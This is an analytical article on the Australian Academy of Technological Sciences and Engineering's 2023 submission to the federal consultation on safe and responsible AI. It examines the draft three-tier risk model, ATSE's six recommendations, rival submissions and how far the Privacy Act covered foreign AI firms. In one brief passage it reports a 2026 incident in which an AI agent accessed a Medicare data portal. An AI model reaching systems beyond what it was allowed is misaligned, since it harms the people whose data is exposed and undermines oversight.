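# ATSE's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI in Australia

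## The consultation and its three-tier risk model

In July 2023 the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) sent the federal government a short submission on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). ATSE's *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI Practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023) responded to "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia", a discussion paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) had published on 1 June. The discussion paper included a draft scheme for sorting uses of AI into low, medium and high risk, with heavier duties at each higher tier. ATSE called the scheme "fundamentally the right approach" and made six recommendations, most of them changes to the tiers or to the duties attached to them.

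ATSE is a learned academy, a body of elected experts that advises government and the public. At the time it had more than 900 members from technology, engineering and applied science. It had also worked with the Australian Council of Learned Academies and the academies of science and of the humanities to prepare the *Rapid Response Information Report*, which the department drew on in writing the discussion paper. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, had commissioned the report on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and other media) from the National Science and Technology Council. Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and ATSE fellow Shazia Sadiq wrote the report and delivered it in March 2023.

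The Rapid Response report grouped the risks of generative AI by kind, according to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*. Technical risks included weak security and systems that nobody can explain. Social risks came from using AI where the stakes are high, as in policing or health care, and from AI that deepens existing inequality. The broadest category covered damage to democracy and the environment, and the dominance of a few transnational companies. The discussion paper instead sorts risks by how large their impact is and how long it lasts, so a single tier can include risks of every kind.

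Husic announced the release of both papers together in *Safe and responsible AI*. ATSE welcomed the discussion paper the same day in a media release, *Australia’s top engineers and applied scientists welcome national discussion*. ATSE's chief executive, Kylie Walker, endorsed a "commonsense approach to regulation" and asked for attention to AI's power and water use. None of the six recommendations covers power or water use.

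### What the department asked

The department was looking for gaps in Australian law and ways to fill them, through legislation or voluntary measures such as standards and published principles. Few Australian organisations had taken up AI, and the department attributed this partly to low public trust, so it presented safeguards as a way to increase adoption as well as prevent harm. It defined AI broadly, from simple rule-following algorithms to neural networks, and also included automated decision-making that may involve no AI. The Australian Government described the paper as excluding the labour market and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses, but covering technology with both military and civilian uses.

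The consultation opened on 1 June 2023 and was due to close on 26 July. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later extended the deadline to 4 August in a notice on its website, *Responsible AI in Australia*. The department's *Published responses* records 510 submissions, of which the department published 448, since some respondents had written in private. The Australian Government's January 2024 reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, lists members of the public, digital rights groups, universities, industry bodies, law firms, health organisations and government agencies among the respondents.

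Respondents had 20 questions to work from, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap*, another law firm's note, reprints in full. They fall under six headings of very unequal size:

- Definitions (question 1): whether respondents agreed with the paper's terms.
- Potential gaps (2 to 4): which risks existing regulation misses, what non-regulatory steps would help, and how to coordinate AI governance across government.
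- Responses suitable for Australia (5): which foreign measures are worth copying.
- Target areas (6 to 11): whether the public and private sectors need different rules, where transparency matters most, which uses to ban outright, and what would raise public trust.
- Implications and infrastructure (12 and 13): what bans would do to the technology sector and to trade, and what Australia would need in order to test and certify systems.
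- Risk-based approaches (14 to 20): whether to adopt one, what it should contain, and whether to make it compulsory.

The last group of questions is the largest, and most of ATSE's submission addresses it, although ATSE did not answer question by question. Question 20 asked whether a risk-based scheme should bind public bodies, private ones or both, and whether it should bind developers (the organisations that build AI systems), deployers (those that put them to use) or both. Question 19 asked how the scheme could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

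### Low, medium and high risk

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. In *An AI balancing act*, Mellis and Thomas (2023) count more than a dozen other measures in the discussion paper, from public education to outright bans, and note that a risk scheme could guide the use of any of them. The department argued that such a scheme would let duties vary with the setting in which an organisation uses AI, spare harmless uses from heavy paperwork, and still allow organisations to use AI in dangerous settings if they could explain and justify the risk and the cost.

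The department attached a three-tier risk model to the paper, but only as a "possible draft", a phrase that Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023) highlights.

| Tier | Impact | Examples | Main conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor impacts that are limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters; chess programs; shopping recommendations; chatbots that direct consumers to service options | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training |
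| Medium | High impacts that are ongoing and difficult to reverse | Software that assesses a loan applicant's creditworthiness, hires and evaluates employees, or grades students and teachers; chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management |
| High | Very high impacts that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots; self-driving cars and safety-related car parts | Assessment with peer review by external experts, published explanations, further risk management |

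Each definition combines the size of an impact (minor, high or very high) with how lasting it is. A medium-risk impact has to be both ongoing and hard to reverse, so a severe but brief one has no obvious place. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, raised this problem on behalf of a national research centre on automated decision-making. They also described a harder case, in which a system wrongly cuts off a person's social benefits. The agency can restore the payments, so the harm looks reversible, but the person may have missed the rent in the meantime and become homeless. The definitions also give no weight to how likely an impact is.

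In practice, the examples would probably guide organisations more than the definitions. They show that the tiers classify uses of AI. The same technology can fall into more than one tier because, as HSF Kramer (2023) observed, similar technology can carry very different risks in different uses. A chatbot that directs shoppers to the right department is low risk, while one that directs people to emergency services is medium risk. The law firm Sidley's note *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) suggests that even the first kind could become high risk in a medical setting if it follows existing processes that discriminate against vulnerable patients.

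This works well enough for software with one job. It is much less clear how to treat a large language model that thousands of businesses adapt to many different jobs. The department had no settled answer, which is why it asked question 19. Corrs Chambers Westgarth warned that compliance could be duplicated and inconsistent if every product built on the same model had to meet the rules separately. Weatherall and colleagues noted that European lawmakers were struggling with the same problem.

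The European Union's AI Act, still a draft in mid-2023, was the model for the Australian scheme. The European draft had four risk levels. It banned uses with "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring by governments, and placed no compulsory duties on minimal-risk AI. The Australian tiers include no banned category, though the department asked respondents whether there should be one. Even the lowest Australian tier carries some light duties.

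According to Mellis and Thomas, an organisation would first assess the risk level of its proposed application itself, then use that to work out which requirements it had to meet. Weatherall and colleagues noted that the developer or deployer usually knows the system best but also has a reason to rate the risk too low.

### How the duties tighten

The draft sets out six kinds of duty: impact assessments, notices, human oversight, explanations, training, and monitoring and documentation. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, or OAIC (2023), the national privacy regulator, repeats this list in its submission.

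An impact assessment covers the effects a system could have on people. Organisations would complete a basic self-assessment for low-risk uses and a longer, application-specific one for medium-risk uses. For high-risk uses, external experts would review the assessment. The department did not specify how broad these assessments should be, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth could not tell whether they would have to cover human rights, as the Australian Human Rights Commission had earlier proposed for government bodies that use AI.

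Notices tell people when AI is used in ways that may materially affect them, and the medium tier requires these notices in plain language. Other countries disagree on whether notice should be required only when a machine makes the whole decision or also when it does a substantial part of the work, and the Australian draft did not settle this question.

"Human in the loop" means that a person can step in, or has to approve a decision before it takes effect. Sidley describes the medium-tier requirement as "meaningful points of human involvement", and Corrs Chambers Westgarth describes human sign-off for certain high-risk decisions, depending on how complex and risky they are. The department conceded that this could be too burdensome where a system makes decisions in bulk, which is often why organisations buy one. Weatherall and colleagues worried that human oversight can sometimes add to a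 system's problems or hide them.

At low risk, the organisation would give a general account of the system. In the medium tier, as ATSE read the draft, it would explain decisions to the individuals involved, and in the high tier it would publish an explanation of how the system works. Corrs Chambers Westgarth doubted that true explanations are technically possible for the more advanced kinds of machine learning. If that is right, the duty would be hardest to meet for the systems people would most want explained.

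Training begins with the people who use the system and becomes recurring at medium risk. The department also suggested a requirement to name employees responsible for oversight. Monitoring and documentation increase from internal checks at low risk to frequent ones at medium risk and external audits at high risk. Weatherall and colleagues pointed out that none of the requirements deals with data quality.

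The step from medium to high is therefore a bigger change than the step from low to medium. Between low and medium, an organisation does the same things more often and in more detail, but it still checks itself. Only the high tier adds outside reviewers and auditors.

Hiring software is one of the medium-risk examples. An employer that used AI to screen job applicants would do its own assessment of the system, tell applicants about it in plain language, explain its decisions to them and keep people involved at meaningful points. The National Law Review's *Australia* (2023) adds frequent internal monitoring and staff training for this kind of use. No outside expert would have to review the results. ATSE chose recruitment as its main example of a medium-risk system that can seriously harm the people it is used on, and two of its recommendations came from that example.

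### The six recommendations

ATSE dated its submission 26 July 2023, the original deadline, and ATSE posted it on its website under the date of 4 August, the extended one. The numbering needs some care. ATSE lists its recommendations in an opening summary and repeats them through the body of the document, but numbers 5 and 6 change places between the two. The body also adds a second set of principles to Recommendation 1, from the engineering association IEEE. In the summary's order, which the web page follows, ATSE asked the government to:

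1. Keep Australia's AI rules consistent with the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and able to adapt to future technology.
2. Extend the graded duties to AI systems still under development.
3. Test a system's risk category against its real-world outcomes, with experts in ethical AI and representatives of the people affected as the judges.
4. Require aggregate reporting for medium-risk systems, meaning results across all the people a system affects.
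5. Include in the definition of each tier the risk from data inputs: the data that developers train a system on and the data that users put into it.
6. Hold every AI system operating in Australia to Australian privacy and data security rules, wherever its servers are.

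## How ATSE would change the risk tiers

Recommendations 2 to 5 would change when the duties begin, how a system gets its category, what organisations have to report and which facts count as risk. ATSE gave reasons for each change but left most of the practical details open. Some of these gaps are easy to fill, but others are harder because the recommendations conflict in places, most clearly over hiring software.

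### Systems still in development

The department's draft sorts AI by use, and its examples are systems already deployed. ATSE wanted the duties to start earlier. It cited the Rapid Response report, which divides AI development into six major steps. Four of them happen before public release, so rules that began at release would miss them.

The count proves little by itself because it doesn't show at which step the harm arises. A better argument is that developers choose the training data and run the tests during those early steps, and both shape what the finished system does. Weatherall and colleagues reached a similar view for a different reason. They argued that AI can do harm so fast and on such a scale that regulators should require developers to reduce risks during design, rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards.

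Under Recommendation 2, the requirements for a system still in development would rise with its potential impact, much as they do for released systems. They would cover the training data, the tests, and the storage of data the tests produce. Developers would also have to look for effects beyond the test environment and consult the groups their system is likely to affect. ATSE asked the government to keep these requirements light enough not to stifle research.

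ATSE also proposed one outright ban, on testing any product where the tester could reasonably expect large or irreversible impacts on people or on critical systems, including government services and decisions. Taken literally, this would stop most live trials of high-risk AI. Surgical robots and self-driving cars are in the top tier because they can do irreversible harm, and at some point a developer has to try them on a patient or a public road. Medicine deals with this through staged trials. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), the nonprofit Gradient Institute's submission, cites the preclinical and clinical trials that Australia's drug regulator enforces. ATSE's ban would need a similar exception, with consent and supervision, but ATSE did not propose one.

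Systems with no fixed use are harder to place in a risk tier. The developer of a hiring tool can make a fair guess at whom it might harm, but the developer of a large language model cannot list its future uses, so there is no obvious "potential impact" to grade. McCalman and colleagues at the Gradient Institute dealt with this by separating application risk, which arises when someone puts a system to a particular use, from development risk, which is present in a model before anyone has applied it. They were thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These models gain new abilities unpredictably as developers add computing power, and a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. Researchers had already found that language models could help with making chemical weapons. The Institute therefore wanted developers to demonstrate that a frontier model poses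 no danger to public safety before they release it, whatever its intended use. It agreed with ATSE that regulation should extend to development, but it asked for a separate test, while ATSE proposed to extend the tiers.

Timing became an issue again in November 2026, when the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent had accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). In the AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora of Monash University welcomed the mandatory rules but objected that reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened. He wanted companies to justify powerful autonomous agents before deploying them. That check would still come later than the oversight ATSE requested in 2023.

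### Judging a system by its outcomes

Under the draft, an organisation would rate its own application before using it. ATSE pointed out that a system's actual impact can differ from its intended impact. It gave the example of a company whose system is built to show people the most relevant online advertisements, but repeatedly shows gambling advertisements to people with addictive tendencies. This helps create or prolong an addiction, whether or not anyone intended it. The nearest example in the draft is shopping recommendations, which are low risk, so the company would probably have done little more than a basic self-assessment.

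Under Recommendation 3, the panel of experts and representatives of affected people could then correct the category. ATSE used the hiring example to justify including the people affected. If recruitment software makes a mistake, the employer may hire an unsuitable person and face some inconvenience and a small cost. An applicant whom such software routinely rejects loses income, opportunities and connections, and perhaps their health. An employer that rates the risk from its own side will overlook this harm. It may also have no way of detecting it, because the harm builds up over rejections by many employers and each employer has a record only of its own.

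Nobody knows a system's outcomes before it is used, but several duties, such as an impact assessment, have to come first, so each system's starting category can only be a forecast. Recommendation 3 therefore makes most sense as a second look, in which the judges compare the forecast with the results and move the system up or down. Mallesons expected something similar, since some effects of AI may appear only in practice. So did the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, according to HSF Kramer's summary of the firm's submission. ATSE didn't set a timetable for the second look or a threshold for changing a system's tier, and it didn't say who would choose the representatives.

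The panel would also need evidence, and the advertising example shows a gap between two of ATSE's recommendations. Recommendation 4 requires aggregate reports only for medium-risk systems. The advertising system would start in the low tier, where the draft requires only internal checks, so the panel might never see the figures that would prove the tier wrong. The government could require some outcome reporting from low-risk systems too, but that would add paperwork for the uses the department most wanted to spare.

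### Aggregate reporting and the hiring example

The draft would have employers explain medium-risk decisions to the individuals concerned. ATSE doubted that this would reveal unfair treatment of whole groups, particularly where the AI system generates the explanation and nobody can check it against the system's hidden workings. The government later used similar reasoning in its January 2024 reply. As quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the reply gave "black box" assessment of job applications as an example of how a lack of transparency can hide harm.

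A hypothetical example shows what individual explanations leave out. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 5,000 applicants from group A and 5,000 from group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shortlisted | 500 | 300 |
| Shortlisting rate | 10% | 6% |
| Rejected | 4,500 | 4,700 |

The employer sends 9,200 explanations to rejected applicants. Each might give a plausible, even true, reason, such as too little relevant experience. But a rejected applicant from group B sees one reason and has nothing to compare it with. Only the totals show that the software shortlisted 500 people from one group and 300 from the other. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If every applicant were equally likely to be shortlisted, the two groups' rates would usually be within about one percentage point of each other, but they differ by four.

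Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) describes a real case of this kind. In 2020, an algorithm in the United Kingdom that converted school grades for university entry systematically marked down students from low-income areas, a pattern nobody could have detected from one student's result.

The draft already includes monitoring and documentation, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth understood to cover the outcomes of AI as well as its implementation. An employer might therefore already have the totals. Recommendation 4 would require it to report them continually, across all the system's outputs. These reports would be much more reliable for large numbers of applicants than for small ones. With 100 applicants and the same two rates, the employer would shortlist five people from group A and three from group B, and the difference could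 easily be due to chance. ATSE's phrase "usage-wide reports" could mean pooling the results of every employer that uses the same software. The developer would be best placed to do that, if its customers shared their data, but ATSE did not say whether the duty falls on the developer or the deployer.

The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination either. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 2,500 applicants in group A and 1,500 in group B hold, and the software shortlists only licence holders. It has then chosen 20% of the licence holders in each group, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in how many hold a licence. If 2,500 people in each group held one, the same shortlist would include 20% of licence holders in group A and 12% in group B, and the employer would need another explanation for the gap.

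Even equal rates among licence holders would not clear the employer completely. The job might not need the licence, or people in group B might have had fewer chances to get one. ATSE warned about this when it counted datasets that simply reflect existing disadvantage as biased. Another possible check is whether the system is equally accurate for different demographic groups, a measure that McCalman and colleagues mention for face recognition. This is harder to check in hiring because the employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

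An aggregate report can therefore show where to investigate, but it cannot settle the case. That fits ATSE's aim of using the figures to help people contest decisions, as the first step in a clear process, alongside a public campaign to tell people their rights. Evidence for such challenges can be hard to get. Weatherall and colleagues describe a New South Wales case in which a person asked for information about an algorithm that had denied them social housing benefits. The request was refused, and trade secrets were a key reason. Totals by group reveal far less about how an algorithm works, so a company would have less reason to withhold them. But they help applicants only if applicants can see them, and ATSE did not say whether the reports would go to a regulator, the people affected or the public.

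### Sensitive data as a risk factor

ATSE wanted the tiers to account for the data that goes into a system as well as how its outputs affect people. Developers often scrape training data from the internet and can pick up personal or commercial information without the owners' knowledge. That information may later appear in a model's outputs. ATSE was especially concerned about data on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, which others have often misused or taken without permission. Medical tools need highly sensitive training data to be accurate. Users also enter sensitive data, such as student assessments, test results and private searches, which developers may store to train the next version.

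ATSE did not think individuals could protect themselves. It cited research showing that even people with serious privacy concerns often act against those concerns online.

A program that tidies up a doctor's notes might do little harm through its outputs, which would suggest the low tier, but it handles the medical history of every patient in the practice. Recommendation 5 would probably move it to a higher tier. It is unclear how far it would move, because ATSE did not say which data belongs in which tier or how to combine sensitivity with impact. ATSE did say that all data leaks are irreversible, and irreversibility is one mark of the high tier, so a strict reader could put almost any system with sensitive personal data there.

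Moving a system up a tier might also do little to protect its data. The draft's six duties deal mostly with assessing, explaining and supervising what a system does. An outside reviewer might notice poor security, but human approval of decisions and a published explanation would not stop a leak. Recommendation 5 would work better if it included data protection duties. Recommendation 6, on Australian privacy and security rules, covers some of this.

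Recommendations 4 and 5 conflict in the hiring example. To fill in the table above, the employer has to know which group each of the 10,000 applicants belongs to. If the groups differ by ethnicity or disability, that data would raise the system's risk rating under Recommendation 5. An employer that never asked would hold less sensitive data and might stay in a lower tier, but it could not detect the gap. Collecting such data can also lead to harm. Reset.Tech Australia describes automated checks in the Netherlands that used data on children's ethnicity to flag child support payments and wrongly stopped payments to Black and dual-national families.

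ATSE did not discuss this conflict, but its wording leaves a way to reduce it. Recommendation 5 would count the sensitivity of data "used by AI systems". An employer could keep the group data separate from the screening software and use it only for monitoring, and the department could decide that such data does not affect the tier. Audits could also reduce the conflict. Weatherall and colleagues describe a method in which auditors query an algorithm repeatedly and study its outputs. In hiring, an auditor could submit pairs of fictional applications that differ only in signs of group membership. This would test the software without collecting anything from real applicants, but it would not show how real applicants fared, which ATSE wanted reported.

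### Objections from other submitters

HSF Kramer found general support for a risk-based approach in a sample of the published submissions, so ATSE's starting point was common. The disagreements were about who should set the risk category, what should count towards it, and whether a single scale of risk can work.

Weatherall and colleagues, writing for the research centre ADM+S, gave the approach only qualified support, partly because organisations would have an incentive to underrate their own systems. The European draft avoided this by listing high-risk uses in the law, but it also burdened some harmless systems that fell within a listed use. They suggested a compromise in which regulations would name uses that are higher risk by default, and an organisation could argue for a lower rating in a written assessment. It might also have to keep a record of its reasons, endorsed by a named person.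 ATSE's panel of experts and affected people would address part of the incentive problem, since someone outside the organisation would eventually check the category. Until then the organisation's own rating would stand. A default category would cover that period, so the two proposals would work well together.

Researchers at ADM+S objected to calling systems "medium risk" that the European Union would call high risk. ATSE noticed much the same problem with recruitment software, which was rated medium risk but which ATSE described as a high risk to the individual. Yet it did not ask the department to move recruitment into the high tier, which involves outside review. The ADM+S researchers also argued that organisations will manage risks properly only if they face consequences for failing to. ATSE's proposed changes to the tiers, in Recommendations 2 to 5, contain no penalties.

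Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group concerned with technology and democracy, wanted regulators or legislators to write strict criteria for each tier. It also asked for a category of "unacceptable" uses and for outside review of high-risk and possibly medium-risk systems, which could have covered hiring software. Strict criteria would leave companies less room to underrate their systems than ATSE's proposal does, but they are weaker against risks nobody foresaw. A rule written in advance could easily have put the gambling advertisements in the low tier, and only a later check like the one ATSE proposed would have corrected it.

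Reset.Tech Australia's criteria would include data provenance, meaning where data came from and whether its owners agreed to its use. AI that relies on data of questionable provenance would always be high risk. ATSE raised the problem of scraping data without the owners' knowledge, but its recommended change would count only the data's sensitivity. The two tests can give different results. If a hospital trains a model on medical records with every patient's consent, the data is highly sensitive but its provenance is good. Millions of ordinary public posts scraped without asking anyone have poor provenance, even though they aren't highly sensitive. A provenance test would cover more of what ATSE complained about, but it would also probably put many large language models in the high tier whatever their use, including those used in a shop's chatbot.

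McCalman and colleagues objected to having preset tiers at all. They argued that a system can pose a high risk of one harm and a low risk of another. For example, it may be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation. They also argued that whether a control works depends on the risk and the setting, so a fixed list of duties for each tier will miss some risks and impose useless costs elsewhere. They expected AI rules to duplicate or contradict industry-specific rules, and developers to redesign products to fall outside the legal definition of AI. The two research groups were not fully independent, because Kimberlee Weatherall, who led the ADM+S submission, also contributed to the Gradient Institute's, which referred readers to ADM+S for a fuller discussion of regulating uses of AI.

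ATSE's changes would not resolve most of this objection. Recommendation 3 could place a system in a more suitable tier, but every system in that tier would still have the same duties. Recommendation 5 adds another dimension of risk but still combines it with the others into a single scale. The program that tidies a doctor's notes and the software that screens job applicants could therefore both be medium risk and face identical duties, although the first mainly needs secure storage and the second mainly needs a comparison of results between groups. Recommendation 4 comes closest to what the Gradient Institute wanted because it matches a specific control to a specific harm. But ATSE tied that control to the medium tier rather than to the risk of discrimination, which can arise in any tier.

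The Gradient Institute instead proposed regulating uses of AI through industry rules and general laws such as privacy and anti-discrimination law, updated where necessary. A new expert body would help existing regulators. The government later took a similar approach in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, which relies on existing, largely technology-neutral law. This approach avoids sorting every system into a tier, but it works only where a law already covers the harm or the government is willing to change one. Weatherall and colleagues warned that some harms from AI had no legal remedy in Australia.

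## Gaps in existing law and investment in Australian AI

ATSE's concerns about existing law were mostly about data. It worried about web scraping, the reuse of what users type in, the handling of medical and Indigenous data, and the risk of companies storing data outside Australia's jurisdiction. Recommendation 6 would apply Australian privacy and data security rules to any AI system operating in Australia, wherever its servers are.

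ATSE did not mention the Privacy Act 1988, the main federal law on personal information, or say where that law fell short. In July 2023, the Act already did much of what ATSE proposed in Recommendation 6.

### What the Privacy Act already covered

The *Privacy Act 1988* (AustLII, 1988) applies to the overseas conduct of any organisation with an "Australian link", which section 5B defines. Companies incorporated in Australia have this link, as do foreign companies that carry on business there. Until December 2022, a foreign company also had to have collected or held personal information in Australia. Parliament then removed this second condition, as Smith, Bloch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*, a law firm's analysis. From then on, a foreign AI company doing business in Australia had to follow the Act even if all its servers were elsewhere.

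Another rule covers Australian organisations that send personal data abroad. Suppose a private clinic uses an overseas AI service to summarise patients' notes. Before disclosing the notes, the clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that the service does not breach Australia's privacy principles. The privacy regulator's guidelines already included this duty in OAIC's *Chapter 8* (2014), nine years before ATSE's submission. The current guidelines, OAIC's *Chapter 8*, add that the sender is accountable for the recipient's breaches, though there are exceptions to the duty. According to OAIC's *Sending personal information overseas*, the clinic may be accountable even if it is arguably "using" the notes through a contractor rather than "disclosing" them.

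The Clearview AI case tested how far the Act extends. Clearview, an American company, built a facial recognition service from photographs its software had collected across the web. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that it had breached the Act, partly by collecting sensitive information without consent (OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians’ privacy* (2021)). The company challenged the finding. On 8 May 2023, eleven weeks before the date on ATSE's submission, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that the Act applied to Clearview. Smith and colleagues explain that the company counted as carrying on business in Australia, even without an office or revenue there, because its software repeatedly copied images from servers in the country.

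The tribunal also found that copying Australians' photographs from a social network's overseas servers did not count as doing business in Australia, and neither did copying them from a website with an Australian domain name but a foreign host. In both cases, one overseas machine was sending data to another, and the person who had uploaded the photograph was no longer involved. The answer would change if someone in Australia sent data to the foreign company.

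Most of the systems ATSE had in mind involve people in Australia sending data to a foreign business, as they do when they type questions into a foreign chatbot. The provider would probably have an Australian link wherever it stored the questions, so for these systems Recommendation 6 added little to the law on personal information.

Scraping was different because a developer that avoided Australian servers could collect Australians' photographs from overseas ones and perhaps stay outside the Act. Smith and colleagues suggest that foreign companies consider blocking their own access to Australian servers. Recommendation 6 would not have closed this gap, because it concerns the location of the AI system's servers, while the tribunal's test depended on where the photographs were stored. The recommendation also covers only systems "operating in Australia", so a company could train a model overseas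 on Australians' photographs, never offer it in Australia, and still comply.

Offshore storage also matters because, under section 5B, conduct overseas does not breach the privacy principles if an applicable foreign law requires it. A foreign government could therefore compel a company to hand over Australians' data without the company breaching the principles. ATSE did not discuss this exception. ATSE may have wanted to remove it, but doing so would leave companies with contradictory legal duties.

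Clearview's case also showed how hard it is to enforce the Act against a company with no presence in the country. Clearview withdrew its challenge on 8 August 2023, before the tribunal could decide how the company had to remedy its breaches. The Commissioner's original order to stop collecting images and delete the old ones still stands. In early 2024 media reports alleged that the collection was continuing, though they relied on statements Clearview had made during the case. OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) says that Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind decided in August 2024 not to take further action, and notes that the company had already faced investigations in at least three jurisdictions. Repeating that Australian rules apply would not have been enough to enforce the order without a penalty or restriction that mattered to Clearview.

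Several of ATSE's other concerns are about which data the law protects. The Privacy Act covers information about identifiable people. Much medical training data may fall outside the Act because, as ATSE acknowledged, it is typically de-identified. Knowledge that belongs to an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander community rather than to one person may also fall outside the Act, and a company's confidential data does. Requiring foreign systems to follow Australian privacy rules doesn't protect data that those rules leave out. ATSE's proposal to count data sensitivity in the risk tiers would do more to protect that data.

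### Whether Australia needed new legislation

ATSE discussed what would matter "if this framework is translated into law", but it did not choose between a new AI Act and amendments to existing laws, which was one of the consultation's main disputes. It wanted independent oversight but did not name a regulator, and it proposed no penalties. It asked for a ban on dangerous testing but not on any use of AI, and it did not say how to place a general-purpose model in a tier. The submission has only three pages of argument, so some omissions were inevitable.

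Industry groups tended to prefer existing laws, and consumer and academic groups tended to want new ones, though individual submissions fit this pattern only loosely. The Australian Chamber, a national business body, stressed harmonisation with international frameworks in its *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* so that the sector could keep growing. That is an argument against unusual Australian rules, but it could support an AI Act if enough trading partners pass one. Research Australia's *Responsible AI in healthcare* supported the existing drug and device regulator's role in overseeing AI in medical devices. Researchers in privacy and public law argued in *Discussion Paper Submission* that existing frameworks "will need to evolve".

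The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed an Australian AI Act in its submission, *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023), but it advised against copying the European Act or trying to put every legal duty into a single statute. The proposed Act would define key terms, such as what counts as "reasons" for a decision that AI has informed. It would also set up an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business, and let the minister make detailed rules. Most substantive legal duties would stay in technology-neutral law, which applies to conduct whatever tools people use.

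Davis and colleagues recommended that the government first establish how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps with technology-neutral law where possible. Where a law is adequate but nobody applies it, the government would raise the problem with regulators and courts. Rules for a specific technology would come last, for cases such as facial recognition. ATSE skipped the first step in Recommendation 6. If it had started with the Privacy Act, it might have asked for a rule on overseas scraping or for stronger enforcement.

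One of the institute's examples is a case that existing law could handle without any AI-specific law. In 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago, a hotel comparison website, had misled customers by claiming to help them find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago for each click, and customers overpaid by $38 million. The court ordered penalties of $44.7 million. Like Clearview, Trivago is a foreign company, but it earned money from Australian customers, which probably made it much easier to hold to account.

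Existing law works less well when nobody knows that an algorithm has caused harm, or when the penalty is too small to deter a company. Davis and colleagues wanted the government to look for both problems, and suggested giving regulators more power to obtain information about AI systems. This power would complement ATSE's aggregate reports, since a regulator could demand the figures even if the employer had not published them.

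### Principles and the burden on developers

In Recommendation 1, ATSE asked for adaptable rules consistent with the OECD's five principles: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and secure, and have someone accountable for it.

This was not a large change, since the department's voluntary AI ethics principles, as ATSE observed, already align with the OECD's and draw on the IEEE's. ATSE wanted the government to base its decisions on these principles as it worked out the details. But principles this general often fail to settle a detail. In the hiring example, fairness is a reason to collect data on applicants' ethnicity, while privacy is a reason not to. Davis and colleagues were also sceptical of ethical guidance on its own, saying it had done little to change how organisations behave.

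ATSE didn't explain how rules would adapt. The institute proposed putting the detailed requirements in regulations, which a minister can update faster than Parliament can amend an Act. This would leave companies less certain about what the rules will be in a few years.

ATSE also asked that duties on systems in development not be "overly onerous", but did not define the phrase. One way to set the limit is to distinguish researchers from developers and deployers, as Davis and colleagues did. In their example, an academic who finds a new way to identify people by voice is at first only a researcher. She also becomes a developer when she turns the method into a product to sell, and a deployer if she then uses it in her own laboratory. The law could impose few duties on her at first and add more at each stage. It would still need to cover experiments that are dangerous even if they never lead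 to a product.

### Research and the ability to regulate

The OECD also advises governments to invest in AI and in skills, and ATSE cited this advice to argue for investment during a consultation about regulation. It had already made that argument before ChatGPT's release, in a vision statement that welcomed new federal money for AI but also called for heavy investment in fundamental research (ATSE, 2022). In 2023 ATSE added that underinvestment would weaken Australia's ability to regulate AI that comes from overseas.

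The argument is plausible where regulation depends on technical judgement. An official deciding whether a foreign company's safety tests are adequate needs to understand how such tests can fail, and people often learn that by building and testing models. A country with little AI research will have few people with that experience to hire. Davis and colleagues offer some support, citing the findings of the royal commission into Robodebt, the federal government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, as evidence that governments lack the expertise to oversee AI in their own decisions.

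But a regulator most needs skill in evaluating systems, and a country can pay for that directly without funding research across the whole field. It can also share the work with other countries, as Australia and Britain did when their privacy regulators jointly investigated Clearview. A lack of technical knowledge did not limit enforcement in that case, because the Commissioner had already established what Clearview did and that it was unlawful. More research funding would help a regulator inspect a foreign model, but would not give it more power over the company that made the model.

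In 2025 ATSE proposed a more direct remedy, an AI Safety Institute that would attack models to find their weaknesses, audit them for bias and develop safety benchmarks. ATSE's *Made in Australia* gives the details and recommends that the institute be independent of the department. When the government announced such an institute that November, ATSE called it a "welcome first step" in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025).

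### Australian data and Australian models

ATSE also claimed that Australia needs AI built on "Australian data and Australian models" if the technology is to be responsible and suit local needs. The two parts of this claim need different evidence.

The case for Australian data is strong in some fields. ATSE later cited farming, where soil and climate differ from those overseas, and health care, where Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities need tailored approaches. A diagnostic tool trained on data from few patients in a community may work badly for that community. Local data matters much less for a spam filter or a program that writes code.

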